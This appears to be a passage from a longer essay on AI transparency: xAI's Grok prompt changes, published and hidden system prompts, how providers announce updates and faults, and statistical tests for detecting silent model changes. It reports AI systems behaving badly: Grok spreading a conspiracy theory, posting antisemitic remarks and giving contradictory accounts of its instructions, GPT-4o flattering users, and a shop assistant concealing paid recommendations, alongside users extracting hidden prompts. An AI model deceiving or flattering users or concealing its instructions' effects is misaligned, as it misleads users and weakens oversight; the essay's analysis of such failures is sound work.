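Three times in 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI blamed a change to the prompt of its chatbot, Grok, for what Grok was telling people. These episodes are unusually well documented because xAI published more of its prompts than most of its competitors did.

In February, users noticed that Grok's prompt contained an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said that an employee had added the line without asking anyone, that Musk was not involved, and that xAI removed it as soon as people pointed it out (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). He took this as evidence that open prompts work.

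He had a point, because users could quote the sentence, whereas with a secret prompt they would have had to guess at its wording from a pattern of odd answers. But the users were doing a check that xAI should have done before the change went live. Anyone who asked Grok about misinformation in the meantime, without looking at the prompt, had no sign that it was leaving sources out.

The second change came at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, when someone altered the prompt of the Grok bot that replies to posts on X, Musk's social network. The bot began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, in replies to people who had asked about a baseball player's salary or how often HBO had renamed its streaming service. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, xAI said that the change had bypassed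 its review process. The company promised stricter checks, a round-the-clock monitoring team, and publication of its prompts on GitHub, a site where developers share code and a dated history of every edit, so that the public could comment on each change.

Grok gave answers about its instructions that are hard to reconcile. When CNBC asked whether it had been programmed to promote the theory, Grok answered that it had not. In several other conversations, it said it had been instructed to treat the theory as real, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). A user who got only one of these answers had no way to judge whether it was true.

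In July, less than two months after the promise, Grok posted antisemitic remarks on X and called itself "MechaHitler". Willison looked for the cause in the published prompts. His best guess, in *54 posts tagged “system-prompts”*, was a line telling Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims that were well substantiated. A few days later, Grok's account on X blamed different instructions, including one describing Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison points out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that this text appeared nowhere in the history of the published prompts. Relying on the repository had therefore led him to the wrong line. xAI was updating the repository by hand, and Willison urged it to publish each new prompt automatically when it went into use.

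Publication worked as it should in another case the same month. Users found that when they asked the new Grok 4 for its opinion on a controversial subject, it sometimes searched X for Musk's posts before answering. xAI explained that the model, reasoning that an AI has no opinions and that xAI had built it, looked for what the company or Musk had said. The company then added an instruction to rely on "independent analysis" and pointed to the edit on GitHub, so anyone could read the old text, the new text and the reason for the change.

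xAI said that nobody had told Grok 4 to consult Musk, and that the behaviour came from the model's reasoning and its access to a search tool. If so, someone reading the prompt beforehand would have found nothing to object to. The Decoder describes a similar case from that April, when Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation in tests, although xAI maintained that the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspected retraining or some other control. Different search results might also explain the change, but none of these causes would appear in a repository of prompts. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when someone called for openness about such controls too.

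Prompts also work differently on different models. Willison quotes the programmer Ian Bicking, who thought it credulous to blame the July posts on a prompt at all, because a small edit would not push other companies' models into racism. If Bicking is right, even a complete and promptly updated repository would have shown which edit triggered Grok's posts but not why such a small edit was enough.

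It is unclear how well xAI has kept its promise since then. Around late October 2025, xAI's GitHub page gave 2 September as the date of the last update to the prompts. The prompts may have stayed the same for those seven weeks, or they may have changed without anyone uploading the new versions, and an outsider can't tell which. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts* shows that the repository was still online in 2026, but that doesn't establish that it matched the prompts in use. In April 2026, Willison called Anthropic the only major lab that published the prompts of its chat products, which suggests that he no longer counted xAI.

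### What companies publish, and what they leave out

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) compared eight AI companies in November 2025. Only Anthropic and xAI published system prompts for their leading models. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba published none.

| Company | What it publishes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A core prompt for Claude's own apps, with dated revisions for some models | Other versions, including those for chats with web search |
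| xAI | Prompts for Grok and its bot on X, and the code of its coding tool | In July 2025, the text it blamed for the antisemitic posts |
| OpenAI | The Model Spec, and the instructions for its coding tool, Codex | ChatGPT's system prompt |
| Google | No system prompt for Gemini as of November 2025 | Gemini's system prompt |

Anthropic began publishing its system prompts in August 2024. Willison has converted them into a history that highlights the edits from one model to the next, and he used it to compare the instructions for Claude Opus 4.6 with those for 4.7. But according to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company publishes only one version of the core prompt for current models, used in some chats with web search turned off, and does not publish the versions used in chats with web search. Willison also reported in 2025 that the published text omitted the descriptions of the model's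 tools.

Those omissions matter because tool instructions can determine where an answer comes from. If Anthropic told Claude to search the web less often for questions about medicines, the woman with the ibuprofen question might get an answer from the model's training instead of a current leaflet. She could read the whole published prompt without finding the change.

Disclosure practices differ for coding tools. Anthropic keeps Claude Code's code closed, and Willison had to intercept its prompt to read it. OpenAI publishes Codex's instructions, which for GPT-5.5 included "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons" and various other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. Willison also found the main prompt of xAI's Grok Build in its published code. Programmers can read and compare the published files, but the far larger public that uses ChatGPT gets no official copy of its prompt.

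OpenAI's main public document describes how its models should behave in general, not the current instructions they receive in a given product. The company promises further openness when it adapts a model's behaviour "in significant ways", for instance through system messages in ChatGPT. But OpenAI decides which changes are significant, and nobody else can check that judgement without seeing the messages.

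Users can sometimes extract prompts that companies have not published. When OpenAI launched a study mode for ChatGPT in July 2025, Willison asked it for its instructions in several ways and got the same text each time, so he concluded that the text was probably real. Such extraction helps researchers, but it depends on the model copying its instructions accurately, and a company can make it harder at any time.

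The largest omission from what AI providers publish is the instructions their business customers write. Anthropic's published system prompt updates do not apply to its API, and a business that builds on OpenAI's models decides for itself whether to disclose its prompt. Even if a hotel's chatbot runs on a model from a fairly open provider, guests can't read the instructions that shape its answers unless the hotel discloses them.

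Businesses that use a model may not know all of its instructions either. OpenAI acknowledges in its Model Spec that it may insert system messages that developers don't know about. In August 2025 Willison asked GPT-5 for the date through the API, without supplying one, and got the right answer, so some hidden text must have reached the model. Another user extracted what appeared to be the rest, including a default wordiness setting of 3 out of 10. Willison could not confirm the text, though he thought it was accurate. If OpenAI lowered that setting, Hearthside's customers would get shorter answers, and the shop might spend a day searching its own prompt for the cause.

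Publishing prompts doesn't show how a model was trained or what controls operate inside it. For example, Anthropic's hidden limit on Fable 5 could have worked through steering vectors, which don't appear in prompts.

Governments have begun to ask for system prompts, mostly as buyers and regulators. A US executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them. Vendors can meet the order's transparency requirement by disclosing the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or other documents. In the EU, companies that sign the safety chapter of the AI Act's code of practice agree to report on each model, including its system prompt, the principles it should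 follow and the topics it should refuse. That report goes to the regulator, and a Hearthside customer would not learn about Brightwell through either arrangement.

### What models should answer when users ask

If a company doesn't publish a chatbot's prompt, users can still ask the chatbot about it. OpenAI wants its models to keep confidential instructions private but not to lie about them, such as by denying that they exist. The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 takes a similar position. Claude may decline to reveal a system prompt or to name the model behind a product, but it should not deny being Claude. Because the constitution asks Claude basically never to lie, Claude also should not claim to have no prompt when it has one.

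The constitution also protects users who can't see a business's restrictions on Claude. Whatever the business instructs, Claude should tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't say why, so that they can look elsewhere. If a business had told Claude not to discuss medicines, Claude should still tell the woman who asked about ibuprofen that it can't help with that.

OpenAI gives similar examples. In one, a user asks a business's recipe assistant for the latest sports news. The model should reply that its expertise is recipes and offer to help with those. In August 2026 OpenAI added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to its *Model Release Notes*. In October it reorganised the whole document around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency.

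These rules work better for forbidden topics than for hidden preferences. Someone who is refused an answer about medicines knows she has reached a limit, but the kettle customer gets a friendly, complete answer and has no reason to ask whether anyone paid for it. If she asks, an honest model should not tell her that nobody did. It might decline to discuss the shop's business arrangements, which would at least hint that someone had paid.

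OpenAI separately forbids its models to pursue revenue for OpenAI or other providers of language models. In a Model Spec example, a user on the free plan who is short of money and needs only quick coding hints wonders about upgrading. The model should describe both plans and add that the free one may be enough. Hearthside isn't a provider of language models, so the rule doesn't cover its sales, and the shop's model may pursue any goal in the applicable instructions, including selling Brightwell kettles.

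The same gap appears in OpenAI's public promises. *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, commits OpenAI never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. OpenAI encourages businesses that use its API to follow the same principles but does not require them to. A rule in the February 2025 version of the Model Spec comes closer to the Brightwell case. According to McKay's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update*, it barred developers from feigning neutrality while secretly pushing an agenda. Hearthside's second instruction seems to do that, unless "agenda" refers only to politics.

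OpenAI defends giving businesses so much freedom by arguing that a business that restricts its users too tightly should lose them to a rival. This is reasonable for restrictions, because people notice when an assistant refuses to help. But it fails for hidden preferences, because customers who don't know about the Brightwell sentence can't leave over it. Competition would then reward the shop for concealing the sentence, since the shop earns a fee that more honest competitors forgo.

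Users also cannot count on a model to follow its rules. OpenAI acknowledges in the Model Spec that the models in its products do not yet fully reflect it. Willison wrote about a user who asked Grok 4 Heavy, a more expensive version of Grok, for its prompt. The model said it couldn't show the prompt and, when asked whether its instructions forbade this, replied "Yes." It seemed to be openly keeping its prompt secret, but Willison then added two other explanations. A display fault might have hidden the text, or Grok might have been searching the web and finding the published prompt of the ordinary Grok 4. He could not tell from the outside which explanation was true.

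### What a business may reasonably keep to itself

Businesses have a respectable reason to keep prompts private, because a good prompt can take months of work and a competitor could copy it in seconds. OpenAI, for example, wrote its study mode prompt with teachers and specialists in how people learn. This is a reason to keep the wording secret, but it gives a shop no right to hide that it takes money for recommendations, since that fact is not an invention a competitor could steal.

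Security is another reason to keep instructions private. *OpenAI Policies & Instructions*, from the University of California, San Francisco, cites security and misuse to explain why OpenAI does not publish its system instructions. The argument is strong for some lines in a prompt and weak for most others. Suppose Hearthside's assistant approves refunds under €50 without asking for a photograph of the damage. If the shop published that instruction, it would soon receive many claims for €49. But publishing an instruction to keep answers short would not help an attacker.

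Keeping some instructions secret is a normal part of bargaining. A car dealer might authorise its chatbot to go 8 percent below the list price, and buyers would want to know that figure. But they already expect a dealer to have a lowest price and not to disclose it, so the secrecy doesn't mislead them about what kind of conversation they are having.

By the same reasoning, Brightwell is a less innocent case than one in the Model Spec, in which a store called Acme tells its assistant not to mention other stores and to steer customers towards its own products. That instruction works against a customer who would do better elsewhere, but anyone talking to Acme's assistant on Acme's website can guess that it is meant to sell Acme's goods. Hearthside told its assistant to find the best product, and its customers believed that it did. An instruction to promote something needs more disclosure the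 further it departs from what customers would assume.

The prompt is also long, and even a willing reader would struggle to find one sentence about Brightwell among pages on tone, delivery times and returns. Hearthside could meet a demand for openness by publishing the whole prompt while most of its customers learned nothing. Researchers and journalists read Grok's prompt, but few of them will take an interest in a kitchenware shop's.

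### Between secrecy and full publication

A business can disclose what an instruction does without publishing its text. A possible division for a shop's prompt might look like this:

| Instruction | Reason for secrecy | What the customer should learn |
|---|---|---|
| Keep answers under 100 words | None to speak of | Nothing, unless she asks |
| Do not discuss medicines | None to speak of | That the assistant won't cover medicines, when she asks about one |
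| Go up to 8 percent below the list price | Bargaining | Nothing beyond what buyers already expect |
| Send certain refund claims to a person for a fraud check | Security | That a person will review her claim |
| Recommend Brightwell first | The fee may be confidential | That Brightwell pays for the placement, next to the recommendation |

In the Brightwell case, one sentence would be enough: "We list Brightwell products first because Brightwell pays us." The size of the fee and the wording of the prompt can stay private. The sentence should appear next to the recommendation, because only people who already suspected something would look for it on a separate page.

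A short public summary is easy for customers to read and suits instructions that apply to every conversation. Hearthside could explain in three sentences that its assistant covers only products in its catalogue, does not compare prices with other shops, and favours one sponsor. But a summary can be worded to flatter the company. A shop might write that its assistant "highlights selected partners", and few people would realise that those partners pay. Summaries also go out of date. If the shop adds a second sponsor in June and forgets to edit the page, the summary becomes misleading in the same way xAI's repository was in July 2025.

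A dated log shows changes more clearly. An entry such as "12 May: the assistant now recommends Brightwell products first, because Brightwell pays us" would let a customer who bought a kettle in April and returns for a toaster in June see what has changed. The log also helps the shop's staff, who may have to explain to her why the assistant no longer recommends the same brand. The shop would still need the line next to the recommendation.

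The Grok episodes suggest that a log also needs some link to the text actually in use. Automatic publication would prevent honest lapses of the kind Willison criticised. A company could also attach to each answer a hash of its instructions, a short code computed from the text that changes if even one character does. An auditor who later received the full prompt could compute the code again and confirm that this version had produced the answer. The calculation would have to exclude the date and the customer's details, or every conversation would have its own code. A company could still attach a false hash, but an employee who noticed would then have clear evidence of deception rather than of a late upload.

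The provider is well placed to check the businesses that use its models, because their prompts pass through its API. It could require them to disclose paid preferences, and it could automatically scan for prompts that mention a sponsor and ask the model to conceal it. Scanning would not reveal trade secrets to anyone who doesn't already have them. Businesses might reasonably dislike having a supplier read their prompts for this purpose, particularly if the supplier also competes with them.

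Disclosing only the instructions that work against users would keep notices few and short, but the business that wrote the instructions would usually decide which ones those are. According to Babuschkin, the employee who told Grok to ignore certain sources thought the change would help, so that employee probably would not have listed it as harmful to users. A rule would work better if it depended on what an instruction contains instead of on the writer's opinion of it. For instance, a business could be required to disclose any instruction to favour a named company, product or person, to ignore particular sources, or to conceal a payment. That rule would cover both the Brightwell sentence and the February line in Grok's prompt.

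## Announcing updates and faults, and detecting those left unannounced

The shop that added a sentence about Brightwell knew exactly what it had changed. A provider that retrains a model often knows only which data and settings it altered, and may not learn how the answers differ until users complain. When something breaks, the provider may not know for weeks that anything has changed. Even an honest announcement may therefore leave out what matters most to users.

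### Where providers announce changes

Providers mainly use four channels:

| Channel | Usual timing | What it covers | Likely readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release notes | The day of an update | What the provider meant to improve | Developers and keen users |
| Status page | During or just after a fault | Which products have a problem, and whether it is fixed | Developers who suspect a fault |
| Retirement notice | Days to months ahead | Which model will go, when, and what replaces it | Users of that model |
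| Fault report | Days or weeks after the repair | Causes, dates and numbers | Engineers and journalists |

Providers write all four for people who use the product, so the loan applicant would find nothing in them about the bank's scoring model.

Release notes can contain very little detail. OpenAI's entire entry for 5 November 2024 is one sentence announcing that it had updated GPT-4o mini for certain users. Three months earlier, the company reported that users tended to prefer a new version of GPT-4o, but admitted that it could not say exactly how the answers differed, because measuring and describing such differences was still a research problem.

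### The update that made GPT-4o flatter people

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI moved ChatGPT users to a new version of GPT-4o. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

The cause lay in training. OpenAI trains its models by scoring their answers with several reward signals and making high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, it added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes that the new signal, together with other changes, weakened the main signal that had limited flattery. This was a change of objective because it altered what training rewarded, although nobody at the company intended to make the model flatter users.

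The 25 April release note described the new version as "more proactive and better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes". A man who told ChatGPT that he was about to quit his job, and got warm encouragement, could have read that note without suspecting that the update had influenced the reply.

OpenAI could not have announced the flattery, known technically as sycophancy, because none of its pre-launch tests measured it. Its standard tests gave good results, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. But OpenAI knew that it had begun training on users' ratings and that some of its expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. A note containing those two facts would have given users a reason to be careful.

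By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day. OpenAI therefore gave users three versions in less than a week, all called GPT-4o: the new model, the new model with emergency instructions, and the old model. It reported the reversal in a release note on 29 April and published a full explanation on 2 May. OpenAI admitted that it had not announced the update because it expected the effect to be subtle.

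The company promised to announce even subtle updates and to explain their known limitations. It seems to have kept the first promise better than the second. By 2026 its release notes covered small changes of tone, such as an update on 16 March that cut teasing phrases like "You'll never believe…". However, the entries for that update and for another on 3 March list only improvements.

An accidental change also went uncorrected for weeks. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI shortened the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on questions at its Standard and Light settings, because users seemed to prefer faster answers. The same update mistakenly shortened the Extended setting, which is for people who would rather wait for a more careful answer. Until OpenAI restored it on 4 February, people who had chosen Extended got less thinking under the same label.

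### Faults that Claude's users noticed first

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had become worse or inconsistent. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes the three faults that Anthropic eventually found, all in the systems that run its models. The first sent some requests to the wrong servers. The second, a wrong setting on servers that use Google's AI chips, corrupted the text as the model produced it. The third was a bug in the compiler that translates Anthropic's code into instructions for those chips, and it disrupted the step that picks the most likely next words.

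The first fault began on 5 August. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a status page entry posted 35 days later on 9 September, gave dates for two of the faults and reported that both had been fixed. Anthropic was still investigating complaints about Opus 4.1, although the corruption it later identified in that model had stopped on 28 August. On 12 September it announced that it had found all the causes, and on 17 September it published a technical report.

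The status page and the later report give different impressions of how much went wrong. According to the status page, the first fault affected "a small percentage" of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. According to the later report, the share reached 16 percent in the worst hour, on 31 August. Both can be true, because the share was much lower for most of the month, but someone who relied on Claude that day would have wanted to know the higher figure.

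Neither account could help her find out whether the answers she had received were affected. Anthropic could have marked the affected conversations if its logs recorded which server had handled each request. That would have been most useful to people who had already acted on a bad answer, since fixing the fault doesn't help them.

Anthropic also stated that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. Many users suspect providers of doing this to save money, and they cannot tell from the outside whether a drop in quality is a fault or a deliberate choice. Anthropic's account is detailed and plausible, but users cannot verify it.

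In spring 2026, users of Claude Code made similar complaints. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes, none of which affected the API.

On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default effort, which determines how long the model thinks, from high to medium, because at high the program sometimes thought for so long that it seemed frozen. Anthropic explained the change in an in-product message, and when users complained that Claude seemed less intelligent, it added a notice at startup and made the setting easier to find. Most people stayed on medium anyway. Some may have been happy with it, but the complaints continued and Anthropic restored the old default on 7 April, which suggests that telling people they can change a setting does little to fix a bad default.

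The second change, on 26 March, was meant to speed up sessions idle for more than an hour by deleting the model's old reasoning once. A bug made the program delete it again at every later step. Claude kept editing code without the record of why it had made its earlier choices, so it repeated itself and seemed forgetful. Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard for Anthropic's staff to reproduce, and they needed more than a week to find the cause. They fixed the bug on 10 April.

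On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt that limited Claude to 25 words between actions and usually to 100 words in its final answer. Several weeks of testing had found no harm. A broader set of tests then showed a 3 percent drop on one measure, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

Anthropic published its explanation on 23 April, after it had dealt with all three. A dated log of changes to settings and instructions, of the kind Abraham and Bucknall's component trigger would require, could have helped users before Anthropic itself understood the problem. A programmer whose results worsened on 17 April could have seen the new word limit in the log and asked for longer answers.

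| Change | Began | Problem recognised | Public account | Ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flatters users | 24 April 2025 | 27 April | 29 April, in full on 2 May | 28–29 April |
| Claude requests go to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | By 9 September | 9 September, in full on 17 September | 4 September |
| Claude Code thinks less by default | 4 March 2026 | After users complained | Message in the product at the time | 7 April |
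| Claude Code loses its earlier reasoning | 26 March 2026 | By 10 April | 23 April | 10 April |
| Claude Code must keep answers short | 16 April 2026 | By 20 April | 23 April | 20 April |

### Retiring a model that people were attached to

A retirement is much easier to announce in advance, because the provider chooses the date. On 29 January, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT on 13 February, 15 days later. It had previously withdrawn GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, but brought it back after subscribers objected. Some needed more time to adapt their work, and others preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

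OpenAI justified the retirement by pointing out that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. That is 100,000 people for every 100 million who use ChatGPT in a day, and they were probably the people who cared most about the model.

OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* (2026) explains that customers on its business and education plans had more time, and could keep using GPT-4o until 3 April in custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that customers set up for a particular purpose. Developers could keep using it through the API. People could return to old conversations, even ones they had kept up for a year, and find them intact, but a newer model would reply.

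On 28 May 2026, OpenAI gave users 30 days' notice before retiring GPT-4.5 and 90 days' notice before retiring o3. It had earlier given 15 days' notice for GPT-4o, which seems short by comparison, especially since OpenAI had learned the previous summer how attached some users were to that model.

For some users, the loss resembles a bereavement. In 2023 the company behind Replika, an app that offers AI companions, removed erotic roleplay without announcing the change first. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) compares users' Reddit posts from before and after the change. Afterwards, users wrote more about grief, in the words people use when someone close dies, and feared that their companion would never be itself again. They also mentioned mental health problems more, demanded more refunds, and expressed more anger and disgust at the company.

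The comparison can't prove that the update caused all of this, or separate the effect of losing the companion from the effect of having no warning. People who post on Reddit may also be unusually attached to their companions. Although advance notice wouldn't have given users back what they lost, it would have let them say goodbye, save their conversations or cancel a subscription before it renewed, and spared them days of wondering what had happened.

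### What an update notice does to trust

Experiments suggest that people need to be told when a model changes. In *What Lies Beneath?* (Mohanty, Lim and Luther, 2023), participants used facial recognition software to identify faces in eight historical photographs each. For each photograph, the software used one of two models, chosen at random, and participants then judged whether the model had changed since the previous photograph. The paper reports that they had difficulty noticing the updates, even though they were repeatedly asked to look for them.

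A bare announcement can mislead people in a different way. In *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024) had 300 people classify shapes or animals with a simulated AI. Some items were familiar, like a rectangle or a horse, so anyone could spot a mistake. Others were invented or obscure, so participants had to rely on the AI. The AI's advice was accurate at first, then unreliable, then accurate again. Before the last phase, participants got an apology, a denial, a promise to do better, a message that the model had been updated, or no message.

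The update message worked best, raising trust above its original level even though the AI was equally accurate for every group. The AI had improved in the experiment, so some recovery of trust was justified, but the same message would presumably reassure people after an update that fixed nothing. A provider that wants to restore confidence after a fault therefore has a reason to announce an update and say little about what it changed.

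*Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) tested whether examples help people judge an update. The 280 participants trained a simple agent that moved around a grid, collecting coloured balls and avoiding lava. After each of five rounds of corrections, the software offered an updated agent, which was sometimes worse than the old one. One group got only a text notice. The others watched the old and new agents side by side, on the grid they had just corrected, on a random grid, or on a grid chosen because the two agents performed most differently there.

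When an update had made the agent worse overall, people who saw the grid with the largest difference made the right choice 72.7 percent of the time. Those who saw the grid they had just corrected were right 42 percent of the time, which is worse than chance. They tended to notice that the agent had learned from their corrections but miss that it now did worse elsewhere. Yet they were just as satisfied with the demonstration as the other group. A provider therefore can't find out whether its update notices work by asking users whether they like them.

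The group that got only a text notice ended up with the weakest agents. But the software installed every update for that group automatically, so its result reflects having no choice as well as seeing no examples. The grid is also far simpler than a chatbot.

The idea should still carry over. In April 2025, a notice could have shown how the old and new versions of GPT-4o each replied to a man planning to put his savings into a friend's restaurant. If the old version asked about the risks and the new one called him brave, he would have understood the change faster than from a description. But the provider would first have to find such a pair of answers, and it has little desire to publicize one in which the new version does worse.

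Changing how a system explains itself has a weaker effect. *Watch Out for Updates* (Wang and Yin, 2023) found that new explanations after an update could alter people's trust and satisfaction, but not how often they followed the advice. A notice that reports only higher accuracy can also mislead. Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners* reports that even a more accurate update can hurt the performance of people who had learned when to rely on the old version.

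### What nine providers put on the record

The Silent Updates Scorecard measures how well outsiders can follow changes to AI models. Abraham and Bucknall scored nine providers on 29 questions, on topics such as version names, changelogs, retirement policies and safety evaluations. The maximum score was 37 points, or 35 for Cohere and AI21, which had no comparable chatbot.

| Provider | Points | Share of its maximum |
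|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 23 | 62.2% |
| Cohere | 22 | 62.9% |
| Anthropic | 20 | 54.1% |
| Google | 18 | 48.6% |
| xAI | 15 | 40.5% |
| Mistral | 15 | 40.5% |
| DeepSeek | 15 | 40.5% |
| AI21 | 12 | 34.3% |
| Meta | 8 | 21.6% |

The mean was 16.4 points, or 44.4 percent of 37. OpenAI has the most points, and Cohere has the highest percentage because its maximum is lower. The individual answers are more informative than the ranking:

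| What outsiders can find | Providers |
|---|---|
| Model names with a version or date | 9 of 9 |
| A changelog or release notes | 8 of 9 |
| Numerical results from safety tests | 7 of 9 |
| Documentation of a fixed version that developers can keep using | 5 of 9 |
| Changes in the behaviour of existing versions | 4 of 9 or 3 of 9 |
| Changes marked as relevant to safety | 2 of 9 |
| A list showing which snapshot each general name points to | 2 of 9 |
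| The exact snapshot that went through safety testing | 1 of 9, in part |
| A way to check that the model in use is the one tested | 0 of 9 |

The figure for behaviour changes is uncertain because it is four providers in the paper's text but three in its coded score. The printed tables don't include the item, so they can't be used to check which is right. Either way, most providers announce new models and prices much more reliably than changes to a model people already use.

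The last two rows mean that a published safety test may not describe the model that answers a customer. OpenAI's report on GPT-5 gives safety results for gpt-5-main and gpt-5-thinking. Developers could use a dated snapshot called gpt-5-2025-08-07, but the report doesn't specify which snapshot produced the results. Anthropic comes closest to linking its results to a released model, since it named the released snapshot it had tested for Claude Opus 4.7. But some of its figures for dangerous abilities are the highest scores among several internal versions, including some without safeguards.

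Many businesses get their models from a hosting company instead of the developer. Abraham and Bucknall scored seven hosts on four further criteria. Fireworks AI met two, and the other six (AWS Bedrock, Azure OpenAI, Google Vertex AI, Together AI, Groq and Replicate) met three. The same model can behave differently depending on the host. Azure adds a content filter by default that OpenAI's own API does not have, and only Together AI discloses the numerical precision at which it runs each model. Hosts also set their own dates for retiring models. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its API on 20 April 2026, while Bedrock listed it until 10 September.

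One person did all the scoring. A co-author checked whether the evidence supported each score but did not score the providers independently, so nobody knows how closely two raters would have agreed. The scores also cover only what outsiders could find. Meta's API had a waiting list for part of the study, which limited what could be checked. Abraham and Bucknall stress that a low score is not evidence of misconduct. The questions mostly reflect what developers and auditors need. One covers whether providers notify developers of changes, but none covers whether they notify chatbot users or the people a system judges.

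Abraham and Bucknall note that the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, an annual rating of AI developers by researchers, also identifies disclosure after release as one of the weakest areas. The average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. These scores also cover matters such as training data and computing power, so they don't specifically measure how companies handle updates.

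### How an outsider can detect a change

Outsiders can also run the comparison behind the drift trigger without the provider's help. They give the system the same prompts on two dates, with the same settings, and collect several answers to each prompt because the wording varies by chance. Testing whether the two sets of answers come from the same source is known in statistics as a two-sample problem.

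A common measure is the squared maximum mean discrepancy, called *D* here:

*D = mean k(x, x′) + mean k(y, y′) − 2 × mean k(x, y)*

The *x*s are the earlier answers, the *y*s are the later ones, and *k* measures how similar two answers are. The first two terms measure how alike the answers are within each set, and the third measures how alike they are across the sets. If nothing has changed, answers from different dates should be about as similar as answers from the same date, so *D* should be close to zero.

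Suppose a patients' charity asks a chatbot whether people with high blood pressure can take ibuprofen, and requires a one-word answer. It asks ten times in March and ten times in June:

| | "Depends" | "No" |
|---|---|---|
| March | 8 | 2 |
| June | 3 | 7 |

Let *k* be 1 when two answers match and 0 when they don't. If the charity compares each March answer with every March answer, including itself, 68 percent of the pairs match. The same comparison for June gives 58 percent, and comparing each March answer with every June answer gives 38 percent. So *D* = 0.68 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.38 = 0.50.

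To find out whether chance could explain this, the charity mixes all 20 answers and deals them at random into two groups of ten. It repeats this many times, and *D* reaches 0.50 or more about 7 percent of the time. That is suggestive, but by the usual 5 percent standard it isn't enough to claim a change. If the charity had collected 20 answers each month and found the same proportions, *D* would still be 0.50, but chance would produce a value at least that large only about 0.4 percent of the time.

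A tester who repeats this every week should use a stricter standard than 5 percent. Otherwise she can expect two or three false alarms a year from a model that never changes.

Real tests use many prompts and longer answers. Model Equality Testing, a 2025 method that Abraham and Bucknall cite, compares answers character by character. Gao, Liang and Guestrin, who developed it, tried it on models they had altered in various ways, for example by storing the weights less precisely. With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test detected the typical alteration 77.4 percent of the time. They then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in 2024, and found that 11 gave answers that differed from those of the weights Meta had released.

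Later methods are much cheaper, mainly because the model writes less. A test that asks for ten 50-word answers to each of 25 prompts requires 12,500 words, but only 250 if each answer is one word. Chauvin and colleagues request a single token, the unit of text a model produces, and record the probability the model gave it. Averaging these probabilities over repeated requests detects changes as small as one step of further training, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier tests. But this works only where a provider's API reports the probabilities.

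In 2026 Chauvin and colleagues proposed another method that needs only the model's text. They look for prompts on which two different first tokens are almost equally likely, so that a slight change in the model can alter which one is more likely. They estimate that this costs about a thirtieth as much as existing methods.

### What such tests miss

A test can show that the answers have changed, but not why. New weights, a rewritten system prompt, a stricter classifier or a faulty server could each have changed the charity's "depends" to "no". A pharmacist would have to judge whether the new answer is better.

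Faults that affect only some requests are particularly hard to detect. If the switch from "depends" to "no" had affected only 16 percent of requests, the share that went to the wrong servers in Claude's worst hour, the gap between March and June would have been 16 percent as large. Because *D* depends on the square of the gap, it would have fallen from 0.50 to about 0.013, and the charity would have needed roughly 40 times as many answers to detect the switch. A provider could exploit this to save money by sending only a fraction of requests to a cheaper model.

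Most of these methods query an API, because a program can send it thousands of identical requests, but they can miss problems elsewhere in a product. The Claude Code problems of 2026 did not affect the API, so even a perfect API test would have missed them. Chatbots are harder to test because memory, web searches and personal settings can change an answer even when the provider has changed nothing.

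The choice of prompts matters too. A set of arithmetic questions would probably not have revealed GPT-4o's flattery, which appeared when people talked about their plans and feelings. Prompts that invite flattery would have been more likely to reveal it, but a tester would have had to think of them beforehand, and OpenAI had not.

Contracts can also discourage testing. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine providers restrict it in some way. Cohere's terms forbid using its service "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses against using their services to build competing products, which they might apply to testing. Counting these broader clauses as restrictions is fairly strict, since many testers, such as a patients' charity, don't compete with the providers. But in July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access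 to Claude under such a clause, with benchmarking reportedly among its concerns. A small research group that depends on the same API for its other work may avoid testing rather than risk losing access.

### Proving which model answered

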